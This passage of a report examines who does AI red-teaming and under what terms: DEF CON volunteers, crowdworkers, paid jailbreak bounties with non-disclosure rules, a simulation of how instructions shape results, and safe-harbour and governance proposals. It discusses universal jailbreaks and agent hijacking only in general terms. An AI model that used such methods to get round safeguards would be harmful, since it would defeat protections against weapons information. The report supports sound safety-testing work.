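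The grey hats earned nothing from their targets, but they chose what to test and when to publish, and their power came mostly from the threat of publication. A bounty hunter gets money and permission to test, usually in exchange for some of that freedom. Many hackers would consider this a good trade, particularly if they would otherwise face legal threats.

AI red-teaming also grew out of content moderation, the job of removing harmful posts from social media. Platforms asked users to flag these posts for free and outsourced much of the reviewing to low-paid workers abroad. When AI companies began seriously testing their models' output in 2022, they borrowed from both traditions, hiring hackers and other experts on short contracts and paying crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks) to do the rest of the work. Red-teamers therefore range from well-paid security specialists to workers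 with few protections.

### Two thousand volunteers at DEF CON

In August 2023, AI Village (a community of AI security enthusiasts) and the nonprofits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI held a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON. Partners from industry, government and civil society helped. One was the AI Vulnerability Database, a project of the alliance that co-produced the Data & Society report, so some of the researchers were close to the event they were studying.

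*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which more than 2,000 volunteers tested models from eight major developers. The organisers had removed the need to know any programming, so community college students and even children took part alongside security consultants, doctoral students and professional red-teamers. Entrants scored points for getting a model to fail in one of 21 listed ways, such as stating something false or showing bias.

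The volunteers gained experience and contacts rather than wages. Amari, a community college student, valued being around so many knowledgeable people. Another student, who chose the name GNAReddy for the interview, said many classmates planned to go back to college and start their own generative AI projects. She had tested a model by asking about her small home town in India, which a professional tester in California would probably not have thought to do, and it gave only a general answer.

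Her example suggests that the companies gained more from the volunteers' variety than from their free labour. If the 2,000 people had each tested for an hour and been divided evenly among the eight developers, each company would have received 250 hours of work, or about six weeks of one employee's time. That is a trivial saving for a large AI company, but no company could easily hire 2,000 people with such different backgrounds for an hour each.

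Afterwards the organisers published a dataset of conversations in which the models had produced harmful content. Humane Intelligence used it in 2024 to create a bounty programme. The programme, which offered rewards, drew on the volunteers' unpaid work, although the volunteers could also use the data themselves. Publishing the dataset made the exercise fairer in one respect, because researchers and smaller developers got the same conversations as the eight companies.

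Singh and colleagues ask whether red-teaming treats the public as something to protect or as a resource to use. Samantha, who helped organise a public event, thought people do not care about the details of AI design and just want protection. Zuri, another student at DEF CON, saw the event as a chance to make AI development fairer, but worried that companies were "just harvesting data" while appearing generous, and that some participants might give away personal information without understanding it.

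Both descriptions fit DEF CON. The volunteers supplied data, and they could benefit from safer models if developers acted on it. Singh and colleagues' main criticism is that such events let the public test finished systems but give it no say in what companies build. A volunteer can show that a chatbot handles questions about benefit claims badly, but cannot decide whether a government should use a chatbot for that job.

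Some specialists object to public red-teaming for the opposite reason. Zhì, an expert on AI risk, complained that companies and their vendors were recruiting people "off the street" and treating the results as valid. Whistledown, who took part in a similar event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, thought beginners needed a gentler introduction and compared the experience to giving caviar to a baby. These are good reasons to train people first, but they matter less if the aim is to learn what problems ordinary users run into, since most users have no training either.

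In May 2025 Anthropic ran a short bounty programme that closed on 18 May. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics (Anthropic, 2025). It invited experienced red-teamers, including some from a programme the year before, and gave them early access to unreleased safeguards. The company said it kept the programme invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback.

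| | DEF CON, August 2023 | Anthropic's bounty, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Conference visitors, including complete beginners | Experienced people whom the company invited |
| Reward | Points, practice and contacts | Up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak |
| What they tested | Models from eight developers | One developer's unreleased safeguards |
| Subject | 21 kinds of failure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

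The two designs suit different problems. Getting past a well-built safeguard takes persistence and skill, so it makes sense to pay a few experts. Experts would be much less useful for finding out what people in many different places consider insulting or wrong. But companies have a stronger commercial reason to pay for some kinds of testing than for others. If bounties pay mainly for testing weapons risks, the study of everyday harms will depend more on people who can afford to work for nothing.

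### The companies' other workers

Gillespie and three colleagues, who all work for Microsoft Research, point out that "red-teaming" sounds like a technique, which makes it easy to forget the workers who do it. In an essay based on earlier studies and published accounts rather than new data, they compare the positions of employees, outside experts, contractors and volunteers.

Employees have the most security, but they may be unable to turn down an unpleasant assignment or raise concerns in public. Outside experts can refuse work more easily. OpenAI asked more than 50 of them, mostly from cybersecurity and the teams that handle abuse on online platforms, to help test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies often give outside experts prestige, credits for using their models, or the prospect of a job in return. OpenAI now offers outside assessors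 compensation, though this can still be in credits.

This suits some experts. Emma, an academic who red-teamed for several companies, told Singh and colleagues that the arrangement mostly helped both sides, because each model taught her something she could use on the next. She added that she did not need the income, and that people who did would be in a different position because the contracts were temporary and had no benefits. A company that offers contacts instead of money will mainly attract people who already have a salary.

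Crowdworkers have the opposite problem, because they get cash but little else. In an early project, researchers at Anthropic hired several hundred of them to get a chatbot to say harmful things. Because they were paid by the task, some workers reused a formula with small changes to complete more tasks and earn more, whether or not the attempts were useful. Ryan, who works on AI security, described the same emphasis on speed over quality. Paying by the hour would reduce the incentive to hurry, though a company would then need another way to tell who was working hard.

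The job can also be distressing. A red-teamer may spend the day imagining what an abuser or a terrorist would ask for and then reading the model's answers. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress people feel when they act against their own values, even for a good cause. Volunteers usually face this for an afternoon, whereas contractors may face it for months with less support than permanent staff get. The DEF CON organisers had therapists on call and took the fact that nobody used them as a sign that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues note that people who need help do not always ask for it.

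Automated testing could spare people some of this. Zhang and colleagues favour tools that reduce workers' exposure or prepare new recruits gradually, but they warn against automating mainly to save money. When social media companies automated moderation, the software wrongly flagged many harmless posts, and human moderators had to check them all.

### Paid, but outranked

Paying red-teamers does not ensure that anyone will act on their findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Ten were at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. Eleven said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. Serious faults found that late are expensive to fix, and the people who find them are unlikely to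 be popular.

One tester from an outsourcing firm worked on weather-forecasting software. His team found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI system, and the engineers defending it could not fix the weakness. He said managers were furious and told the testers to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. Another outsourced tester recalled that his boss began hinting at the same thing on the fifth day of a test.

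Red-teamers found pressure harder to resist when they were junior and few in number. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. These red-teamers were insiders, and some were on the payroll, but they probably had less influence over the product than an outside expert with a public reputation would have had.

Singh and colleagues explain that red-teamers need a different kind of independence from auditors. An auditor should have no conflict of interest with the client, but a red team's job is to help the client improve, so a salary from the client is not a problem in itself. Red-teamers need the freedom to challenge prevailing views in their thinking and their reports, and a manager who asks them to lose on purpose takes that freedom away.

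Pay did not protect people from the worst tasks either. One of the two women in the study said her managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. Several men had found the work upsetting and left or changed jobs, and managers considered women more likely to stay. This is one person's account of one workplace, but it fits earlier research that Ren and colleagues cite on companies giving low-status ethics work to women and minorities.

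Red teams were generally powerless, with at least one exception. A tester suggested using ChatGPT to prepare test material faster, his whole team adopted the idea, and the red team then began to lead the exercises instead of the defenders. Better tools may therefore do more for a small team's standing than higher salaries would.

These interviews cannot show how common such treatment is. Ren and colleagues recruited many participants through earlier ones, more than half of the participants had been red-teaming for less than a year, and the managers they complained about might describe the treatment differently. Chinese companies also face rules that companies elsewhere do not. Still, the study shows that being paid to red-team does not necessarily make someone an insider in any useful sense.

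### Who writes the instructions

One expert in the study by Ren and colleagues tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had drawn up. He checked whether the chatbot would use those terms and did not look for harms that the list left out. The agencies and firms had therefore decided what counted as a violation, though his skill affected how many he found.

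Instructions elsewhere are often looser. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and left them to judge what that meant. Pravin, one of the people Singh and colleagues interviewed, preferred this approach because a company that recruits people for their different values loses the benefit of those differences if it then tells them what is harmful. DEF CON's organisers chose a fixed list of categories so that no important one would go untested. Paras, who had worked on red-teaming in industry, liked lists for that reason but noticed that people given one tend to rely on it, even when the organiser encourages them to look further.

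In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much such choices matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found 13 ways the instructions or their setting varied. These included length, how narrowly the instructions named a risk, whether they defined harm, and what incentives they offered.

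The team then ran a simulation in which an AI model played the red-teamer. They took five sets of instructions for human testers, written by organisations including Anthropic, the red-teaming company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) and three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The AI red-teamer produced 100 attempts from each version and tried each attempt on five models, for a total of 22,500 tests. The team removed faulty responses, and another AI model scored the remaining 20,812 results as successes or failures.

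| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named only a broad harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower type of harm | 16.1% |
| Named a specific example of it | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under test multiplies them by about 1.31. If 17% of attempts succeed to begin with, those changes would raise the figure to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm therefore affected the results nearly as much as the model did. Both estimates are rough because they are based on only three kinds of harm and five models.

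The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than they appear in the table. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove them separately. Each of the five original texts either had them or did not, so another difference between the texts could explain the gap, as the researchers acknowledge. The evidence on length is also less certain, because the 500 attempts produced with each version of the instructions probably resembled one another, and the statistical analysis did not account for differences between individual versions. That evidence therefore rests more on 45 texts than on 20,812 independent results.

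A larger limitation is that no people took part. A human tester can ask the organiser what an instruction means, ignore it, get bored or follow a hunch. The AI red-teamer was also unpaid, so the simulation could not test incentives. A bounty hunter paid only for listed faults has a much stronger reason to stick to the list than a volunteer does, so instructions might matter more for bounty hunters than they did in the simulation.

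The basic argument about instructions holds even without the simulation. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise cannot show the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for. If a company asks only about biological weapons and receives no reports of racial bias, it has learned nothing about racial bias. A volunteer who found such bias would also earn nothing from the company's bounty. Feffer and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes red-teaming results also publish the instructions, or at least describe them.

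Companies also influenced this study, mainly by controlling access to models. Several of the researchers work at Google, which helped fund the research, and the team used a Google model as the judge. The team had authorised access to one family of proprietary models. They asked several other companies for permission to test closed models, received no reply, and did not test them. The main results therefore come from models that anyone can download.

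### Secret even after the repair

Red-teamers may have to limit what they disclose in return for access and the chance of a reward. Anthropic's current *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed, harmful information about biological threats. Accepted participants can use a test version of Anthropic's latest safeguards for free, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already dealt with, or discuss the test questions, safeguards, models or other participants.

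Payment is uncertain because Anthropic decides at its own discretion what qualifies and uses an internal scale to set the amount. If a hunter spends 100 hours on an attempt with a 5% chance of winning the full $35,000, the expected reward is $1,750, or $17.50 an hour, with a 95% chance of earning nothing. The duty of confidentiality applies whether or not the hunter is paid. Anthropic may keep, use, share or publish whatever participants submit, even when they cannot publish it themselves. It may do so indefinitely and with no further obligation to them, including to develop its models.

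There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A method that gets biological weapons information out of one company's model may work on another's, or on an older version that people still use. Repairs to AI models are also less final than repairs to ordinary software. Zhì told Singh and colleagues that no patch for a fault in a model is definitive, so a small variation on a "resolved" jailbreak could succeed again. Even the list of test questions might help someone learn which information matters.

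Keeping the findings secret mainly harms people outside Anthropic. Other developers cannot check whether the same method works on their models unless Anthropic tells them about it. Independent researchers cannot study how safeguards fail, and users cannot tell how often they do. A successful bounty hunter can tell an employer about taking part but cannot show the work, which is a serious loss for someone trying to enter the profession that way. Volunteers who contribute to garak are unpaid, but they can show employers their code.

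The confidentiality terms cover not only dangerous material but also any other information related to the programme, so a participant would apparently need permission to complain in public about slow replies or unfair grading. Such complaints seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Gillespie and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements like these have historically kept content moderators from speaking about their working conditions.

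Computer security uses a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a fault tells the company first, gives it time to fix the fault and then publishes. Anthropic's terms set no date after which a participant may publish. That may be right for biological risks, but a deadline for less dangerous faults would let knowledge spread without giving attackers a head start.

Feffer and colleagues' simulation produced some dangerous answers, and they chose not to publish the raw collection, although no bounty contract required them to withhold it. They offered it on request to researchers and the safety teams of affected companies, and published the methods, overall results and shortened examples. A bounty programme could similarly report how many people tried, for how long, how many succeeded and in what general way.

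### Objections and refusals

Someone who turns down a red-teaming contract because of its terms has little reason to announce it, so public refusals are a poor guide to how many people object. The closest thing to a refusal in the Data & Society interviews is that contracted red-teamers often chose not to discuss a safety problem with the company that had hired them, because they might want to speak or write about it later and feared breaking their non-disclosure agreement. The agreement therefore kept the company from hearing about a fault it presumably wanted to know about.

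Others objected that companies did not tell them what became of their work. David, who audits algorithms, took part in one company's exercise and heard that the developers might use his team's prompts to improve their safety filters, but he never learned whether they did. Singh and colleagues found that companies rarely told outside red-teamers what they had changed. Telling them would cost a company very little compared with paying for the tests, and an unpaid expert who hears nothing back has less reason to help again.

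Some people who run red teams for companies share the concern about secrecy. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a research workshop on AI red teaming, says that non-disclosure agreements often make the practice opaque. Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming work at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, helped write it. The paper does not commit either company to changing its contracts.

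A rule that forced companies to publish everything could lead to easier or less frequent tests. Singh and colleagues cite cases from military and computer security in which organisations tried to avoid embarrassment by making tests easier, for example by taking weak machines offline before a test began. Emily, who wanted much more openness, still made an exception for details that would increase harm.

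Philip, an expert on AI policy, suggested paying red-teamers from public funds and charitable foundations instead of developers' budgets. This would remove red-teamers' fear of losing a client and might pay for tests of harms that companies neglect. It would not free them from non-disclosure agreements, though, as METR found when it evaluated an OpenAI model without payment. Outsiders can avoid such agreements by testing public versions without permission, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued.

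## Rules meant to protect unpaid contributors and independence

A company can make testing much safer for outsiders by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they follow certain rules. This helps people who have found a fault and want to report it, but not people who cannot afford to look for faults, who contribute without knowing who funds the project, or who are outnumbered on a committee by one company's employees. Other rules, most of them from ordinary open-source software, address those problems.

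### Safe harbour and flaw reports

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a comparison of seven leading AI developers, none of which gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the resulting proposal, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by extending its legal protection to academic research on model safety. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

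A promise not to sue still leaves a company free to suspend a tester's account or limit how fast the tester can send questions. A blog version of the proposal, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, therefore asks for a technical safe harbour against these measures as well. It explains that the legal protection would cover only people who follow the company's disclosure policy, and only as far as they could later justify their actions in court. A university researcher can usually call on the university's lawyers, but a volunteer without that help may decide that the finding isn't worth the risk.

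*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a system for handling faults after someone finds them: a standard report form, company reporting programmes with legal protection, and a centre that would pass reports on to everyone affected. The paper has 34 authors. People from Google, Microsoft and the bug-bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd were among those who helped to write it, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

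Suppose a volunteer finds that a chatbot gives worse advice about benefits to people with foreign-sounding names. On the form, she would state which system she tested and when, how to reproduce the fault, which policy it violates and how often it happens. If it happened in 30 of 200 trials, she would report a rate of 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. She could submit the form anonymously and still discuss the fault with the company while it worked on a fix.

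The coordination centre would then send the report to other developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually publish it. This matters because a fault in one model often exists in similar ones. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers now report a fault to a single developer or to nobody. With a centre, the company that received the first report would no longer decide who else heard about it. If AI companies funded the centre, though, it would depend on the firms whose models' faults it was publishing.

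Some findings should stay private temporarily, and a few perhaps permanently. UK AISI says it is an open question what evaluators should share, because openness about methods can make a worrying capability easier to reproduce. Longpre and Appel propose that the centre set a delay for publishing sensitive faults and consider requests to extend it. The benefits example needs little delay because it can't be used to build a weapon.

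### What companies and governments have promised

The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January, is the closest thing to a ready-made safe harbour. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, co-wrote the 2025 paper with 33 others. A company that adopts the framework agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some of its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a shop's chatbot runs on another firm's model, a tester might need the same promise from both companies.

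HackerOne's announcement doesn't name any companies that have adopted the framework. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers choose whether to adopt it. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt the framework can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so volunteers can look for one before starting.

In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks them only to coordinate the timing. This is less restrictive than the confidentiality terms of its bounty. But Anthropic also expects testers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. The volunteer in the benefits example needed 200 trials to measure how often the fault occurred, while one or two would have shown that it existed. Taken literally,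 the policy could discourage testers from collecting the statistics that Longpre and colleagues want in a report.

OpenAI (2026) adopted a different part of the proposal in March, when it opened a bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security faults. The announcement does not mention legal protection. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are breaches of content policy without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI might reward our volunteer if it accepted that the biased advice led directly to harm and had a clear remedy, but it would decide case by case. Attacks in which hostile text hijacks someone's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. An attack that works 20% of the time can still be dangerous, because an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

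OpenAI runs separate bounties for some of the excluded subjects, but its *Bio Bug Bounty* requires accepted applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Among governments, the European Union has gone furthest. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. That access includes the models' written reasoning, where it exists, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, which would rule out closing an account as well as suing. In return, evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and must not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service or use a finding as a threat.

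The company can delay publication for up to 30 business days (about six weeks), or longer only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's bounty has no limit on how long publication can be delayed.

The code has two gaps for volunteers. It seems to protect only evaluators a company has accepted under its own criteria, so someone testing through an ordinary account may get no protection. The protection also applies to models already on the market, whereas companies have the most control over outsiders before release. Following the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on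 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the promise changes anything.

The United States has a narrower protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Cohen told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a test for biased advice involves no break-in, so it is unclear whether it counts as security research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports a wider safe harbour, partly because outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a developer's own staff, but it cannot bind companies.

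Evaluators with a contract can negotiate their own protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that an agreement should list the protected activities, state when protection ends, and explain what happens if a court orders the evaluator to hand over information. It acknowledges that negotiating these terms could make agreements slower and more expensive to reach. An organisation like METR can bear the delay and expense, but no company will negotiate individually with thousands of volunteers, so volunteers need standard wording like HackerOne's.

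### Paying for time without choosing the task

A safe harbour lets people report what they find, but it doesn't pay them for their time, as a stipend would. At $20 an hour, a stipend for one of EleutherAI's most demanding summer projects, at 30 hours a week for five weeks, would cost $3,000 per person. Thirty places would cost $90,000, a little over 3% of the institute's 2025 budget.

Choosing who gets a stipend is difficult. If organisers pick the applicants with the best record of contributions, they will mostly pay people who could already afford to work for nothing. If they pick by financial need, they have to ask applicants about their income and trust the answers. Google's Summer of Code made the choice simpler by accepting only students. To test whether stipends work, organisers could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and see who was still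 contributing a year later.

Grants without assigned tasks, such as Epoch AI's $22.7 million of general support, protect the recipient's freedom to choose what to work on. The recipient still has to think about renewal, but a funder could reduce that worry by committing money for several years or giving a year's notice before ending support.

Having several funders also helps, but it has drawbacks. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, argues that an evaluation organisation should not depend on any single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board. If a project has one funder, with a 10% chance of leaving in any year, it has a 10% chance of losing all its funding that year. With four equal funders who each have the same chance of leaving and decide independently, the chance of losing all its funding in one year falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of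 losing at least a quarter of it is about 34%. The project also has four sets of applications and reports to write, which is a lot for volunteers.

The calculation does not hold if the funders are likely to leave together, either because they belong to the same industry, as several of EleutherAI's early sponsors did, or because they follow the same advisers.

In a pooled maintainer fund, donors pool money and someone else divides it among the people who keep software running. The closest case in AI testing came in September 2025, when a group of Manifund regrantors covered the $50,000 shortfall at Inspect Evals. They gave Arcadia the money quickly and did not assign it new tests to build, but the money covered only three months. Upkeep continues as long as people use the software, so a maintainer fund needs regular income more than a large starting sum.

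It also matters who divides the money. One option in Hertzog's idea for Debian is a vote by the whole membership, which would address the complaint that a few leaders had picked their favourites. Such a vote might direct less money to dull repairs, since people tend to vote for features they can imagine using.

AI companies often give computing credits instead of cash. In April 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million of credits through a cybersecurity grant programme (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*). Credits remove a barrier to running large tests on OpenAI's models, but they don't cover living costs or help with testing a rival's model.

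### Saying who pays and why a change was refused

Disclosure costs less than any of these grants. It is probably most useful when a project tells contributors about its funding before they start, as Epoch AI promised to do after the FrontierMath dispute. A project can't keep that promise if a sponsor's contract forbids disclosure, so it has to secure the right to disclose before it signs.

Employees also have the advantage of knowing what the company wants before they write any code, and a public roadmap would share some of that knowledge with volunteers. OpenAI said it restricted contributions to Codex partly because outsiders did not know its near-term plans, and publishing the plans would weaken that reason. But a roadmap does not give volunteers a say in what goes on it, and it can even help full-time staff get to an item first. A project could reserve some items for part-timers, with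 a deadline of a month instead of a week.

Written reasons for refusing a contribution would help volunteers learn and make favouritism easier to detect, but they take reviewers' time. For the team in the earlier example, which has 50 bad pull requests to reject each week and five hours to spare, ten extra minutes on each rejection would add more than eight hours. A short list of standard reasons, with a right to ask for more explanation, would take much less time.

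Declared affiliations let voters and colleagues see who might be speaking for an employer. OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud computing services, used to encourage candidates for its Technical Committee to declare theirs. *Require declaration of affiliation from TC Candidates* (2025) made this compulsory in May 2025. Candidates must name their organisation in their foundation profile and in their nomination, and election officials check that the two match. Candidates without an organisation can write "Unaffiliated".

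Projects define affiliation differently. Under an OpenStack charter amendment, people are affiliated with any organisation that assigns them to the project or compensates them for working on it. Under the Rust Project's *Leadership Council* policy, they are affiliated with any company or other legal entity that provides a substantial fraction of their income. An engineer at a cloud company who contributes purely as a hobby is therefore unaffiliated at OpenStack but affiliated at Rust, while someone who gets $50 a month from a sponsor for project work is affiliated at OpenStack but not at Rust. Rust's definition seems better at accounting for pressure from an employer, since people can worry about their main income even when nobody has told them what to do. It is also more intrusive, and hobbyists may resent being counted as affiliated with their employer.

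A project could go further and exclude people with ties to the companies it tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers a blanket ban on anyone with past connections to a leading AI developer impractical and undesirable. The field is so small that a ban would exclude many of the people who know how the models work. A less drastic option is to disclose such ties, as Arcadia did for one of its contractors.

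### Membership and elections

The Apache Software Foundation gives membership to individuals, not companies. An employer cannot hold a seat or replace the person in it, and members who change jobs keep their votes. The rule protects a person's standing when a sponsor withdraws, but it does not give part-timers more hours. Bowen, a member since 2002, was already part of this system when he made his complaint about full-time developers. He also thought that some paid developers would move to another project without regret if a manager reassigned them. Because membership lasts, these developers can keep a vote in a project they no longer follow.

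OpenStack avoids this by making votes expire. Under the charter of the OpenStack Technical Committee, foundation members can vote if they have had a change accepted during the last two six-month release cycles. One small correction earns the same vote as a year of full-time work, which helps occasional volunteers. The rule also helps large companies, since one with 50 engineers on the project gets 50 votes. People who only sort bug reports or review code have to apply for a vote or find someone to nominate them, and the committee decides. In GNOME, volunteers did most of the translation and documentation, so volunteers could easily lose more votes than staff under a rule that counts only code.

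Debian's developers elect their leader and can vote to remove him. The 2006 vote over Dunc-Tank gave opponents a fair hearing and showed that there were few of them, but it couldn't make them resume the work they had dropped.

Elections can favour people whose employers pay them to attend meetings, as they probably did in GNOME. OpenStack reduces this advantage by preferring email to meetings and holding its monthly committee meeting in a public text channel. It also keeps formal motions open for at least seven days, so they are always open over a weekend. Bowen's weekend contributor would have time to object to a motion, but not to an ordinary code change that a full-time colleague finished on a Wednesday.

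Serving on a council takes more time than voting. Rust describes council membership as a substantial commitment and asks members to share the duties equally. Each team can name an alternate to stand in, and a decision can go ahead without confirmation from two members, which allows for volunteers' limited time. But if a team's representative and alternate both miss three weeks in a row, the council stops counting that team towards its quorum until the team sends someone. This rule keeps decisions moving, but it is harder to meet for a volunteer with a busy month at work than for someone who attends as part of a job.

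### Limits on seats per employer

Seat limits prevent one employer from filling a committee, even if its employees win the votes. OpenStack allows no more than half of its Technical Committee to come from one organisation. The *Tech Committee Charter* of OpenFeature, which sets a standard for switching software features on and off, limits each organisation to a third of the seats. Rust allows at most two people from the same organisation on a council of six or more, and one on a smaller council. Its seven top-level teams have a seat each, so the limit is two. Huss (2026) confirmed this in *Leadership Council March 2026 Representative Selections* when the latest round of selections began in February.

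For example, a nine-member committee under OpenStack's rules might have four continuing members, two employed by Company A and two volunteers. In the election for the other five seats, the top candidates are three more employees of Company A, one employee of Company B and a volunteer. Without a limit, Company A would have five of the nine seats. The limit allows it four, so its lowest-placed candidate loses the seat to the next candidate who doesn't work there, in this example a volunteer.

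The committee then votes on dropping a test that makes Company A's product look bad. Without the limit, Company A's five employees could have passed the motion 5 to 4, but with it the motion fails 4 to 5. If Company B's product also does badly on the test, though, its employee has the same reason to drop it, and the motion passes 5 to 4 without anyone breaking a rule or making a deal.

Stricter limits make this harder. The table applies four rules to a committee of nine, where five votes are a majority.

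| Rule | Most seats one employer can hold | Fewest employers that can form a majority |
|---|---|---|
| No more than half (OpenStack) | 4 | 2 |
| No more than a third (OpenFeature) | 3 | 2 |
| No more than two people (Rust) | 2 | 3 |
| One person per organisation | 1 | 5 |

Even a limit of one seat per organisation cannot help if everyone eligible has a similar employer. The Rust Commercial Network's *RCN Governance* sets this limit for its steering committee, but all members must work for companies that belong to the Rust Foundation, and the Rust Project has only an advisory seat. This is reasonable for a business group that does not govern Rust, but a safety project that copied the rule could end up with a committee of people from nine different employers and no volunteers.

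In AI safety, organisations may share an interest through a funder rather than an industry. Three nonprofits can count as three employers even if one grantmaker provides most of their money. Rust treats organisations as one if they have substantial ownership ties "or similar", and its council can judge unusual cases, but a grant is not ownership. A testing project using a seat limit to protect its independence would probably need to count major funders as well as employers.

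A limit on members per company can also be broken when someone changes jobs. In 2012, when OpenStack's foundation was choosing its first board under a limit of two people per company, Hansen asked in *Individual Nominations for Foundation Board of Directors* what would happen if a director moved to a different company mid-term. Rust's rules now require members to disclose such a change promptly. Members with the same employer then try to agree on who will step down, without pressure from the employer or deference to seniority. If they can't agree, the council removes one of them at random. That person's team keeps its seat and picks someone else, with up to three months for the handover. OpenStack is more flexible, since two-thirds of the committee can waive the limit until the next election. This avoids empty seats when there are too few candidates, although members from the over-represented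 company can vote on the waiver.

Rust's council, formed after the moderators resigned over accountability, decides by asking members whether they object, not by majority vote. A proposal needs at least ten days for feedback, confirmation from all but two members, and no outstanding objection. Objectors must give their reasons, so nobody can block a proposal by staying silent. Three companies whose employees together held most of the seats could not force a decision on the other members, but a single employee could hold one up by objecting. The moderation team also has a seat, and the council cannot abolish the team or change its remit without the team's agreement.

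The limit covers only the council, and the council leaves most decisions to the teams. A code review team could consist entirely of one company's employees without breaching the limit.
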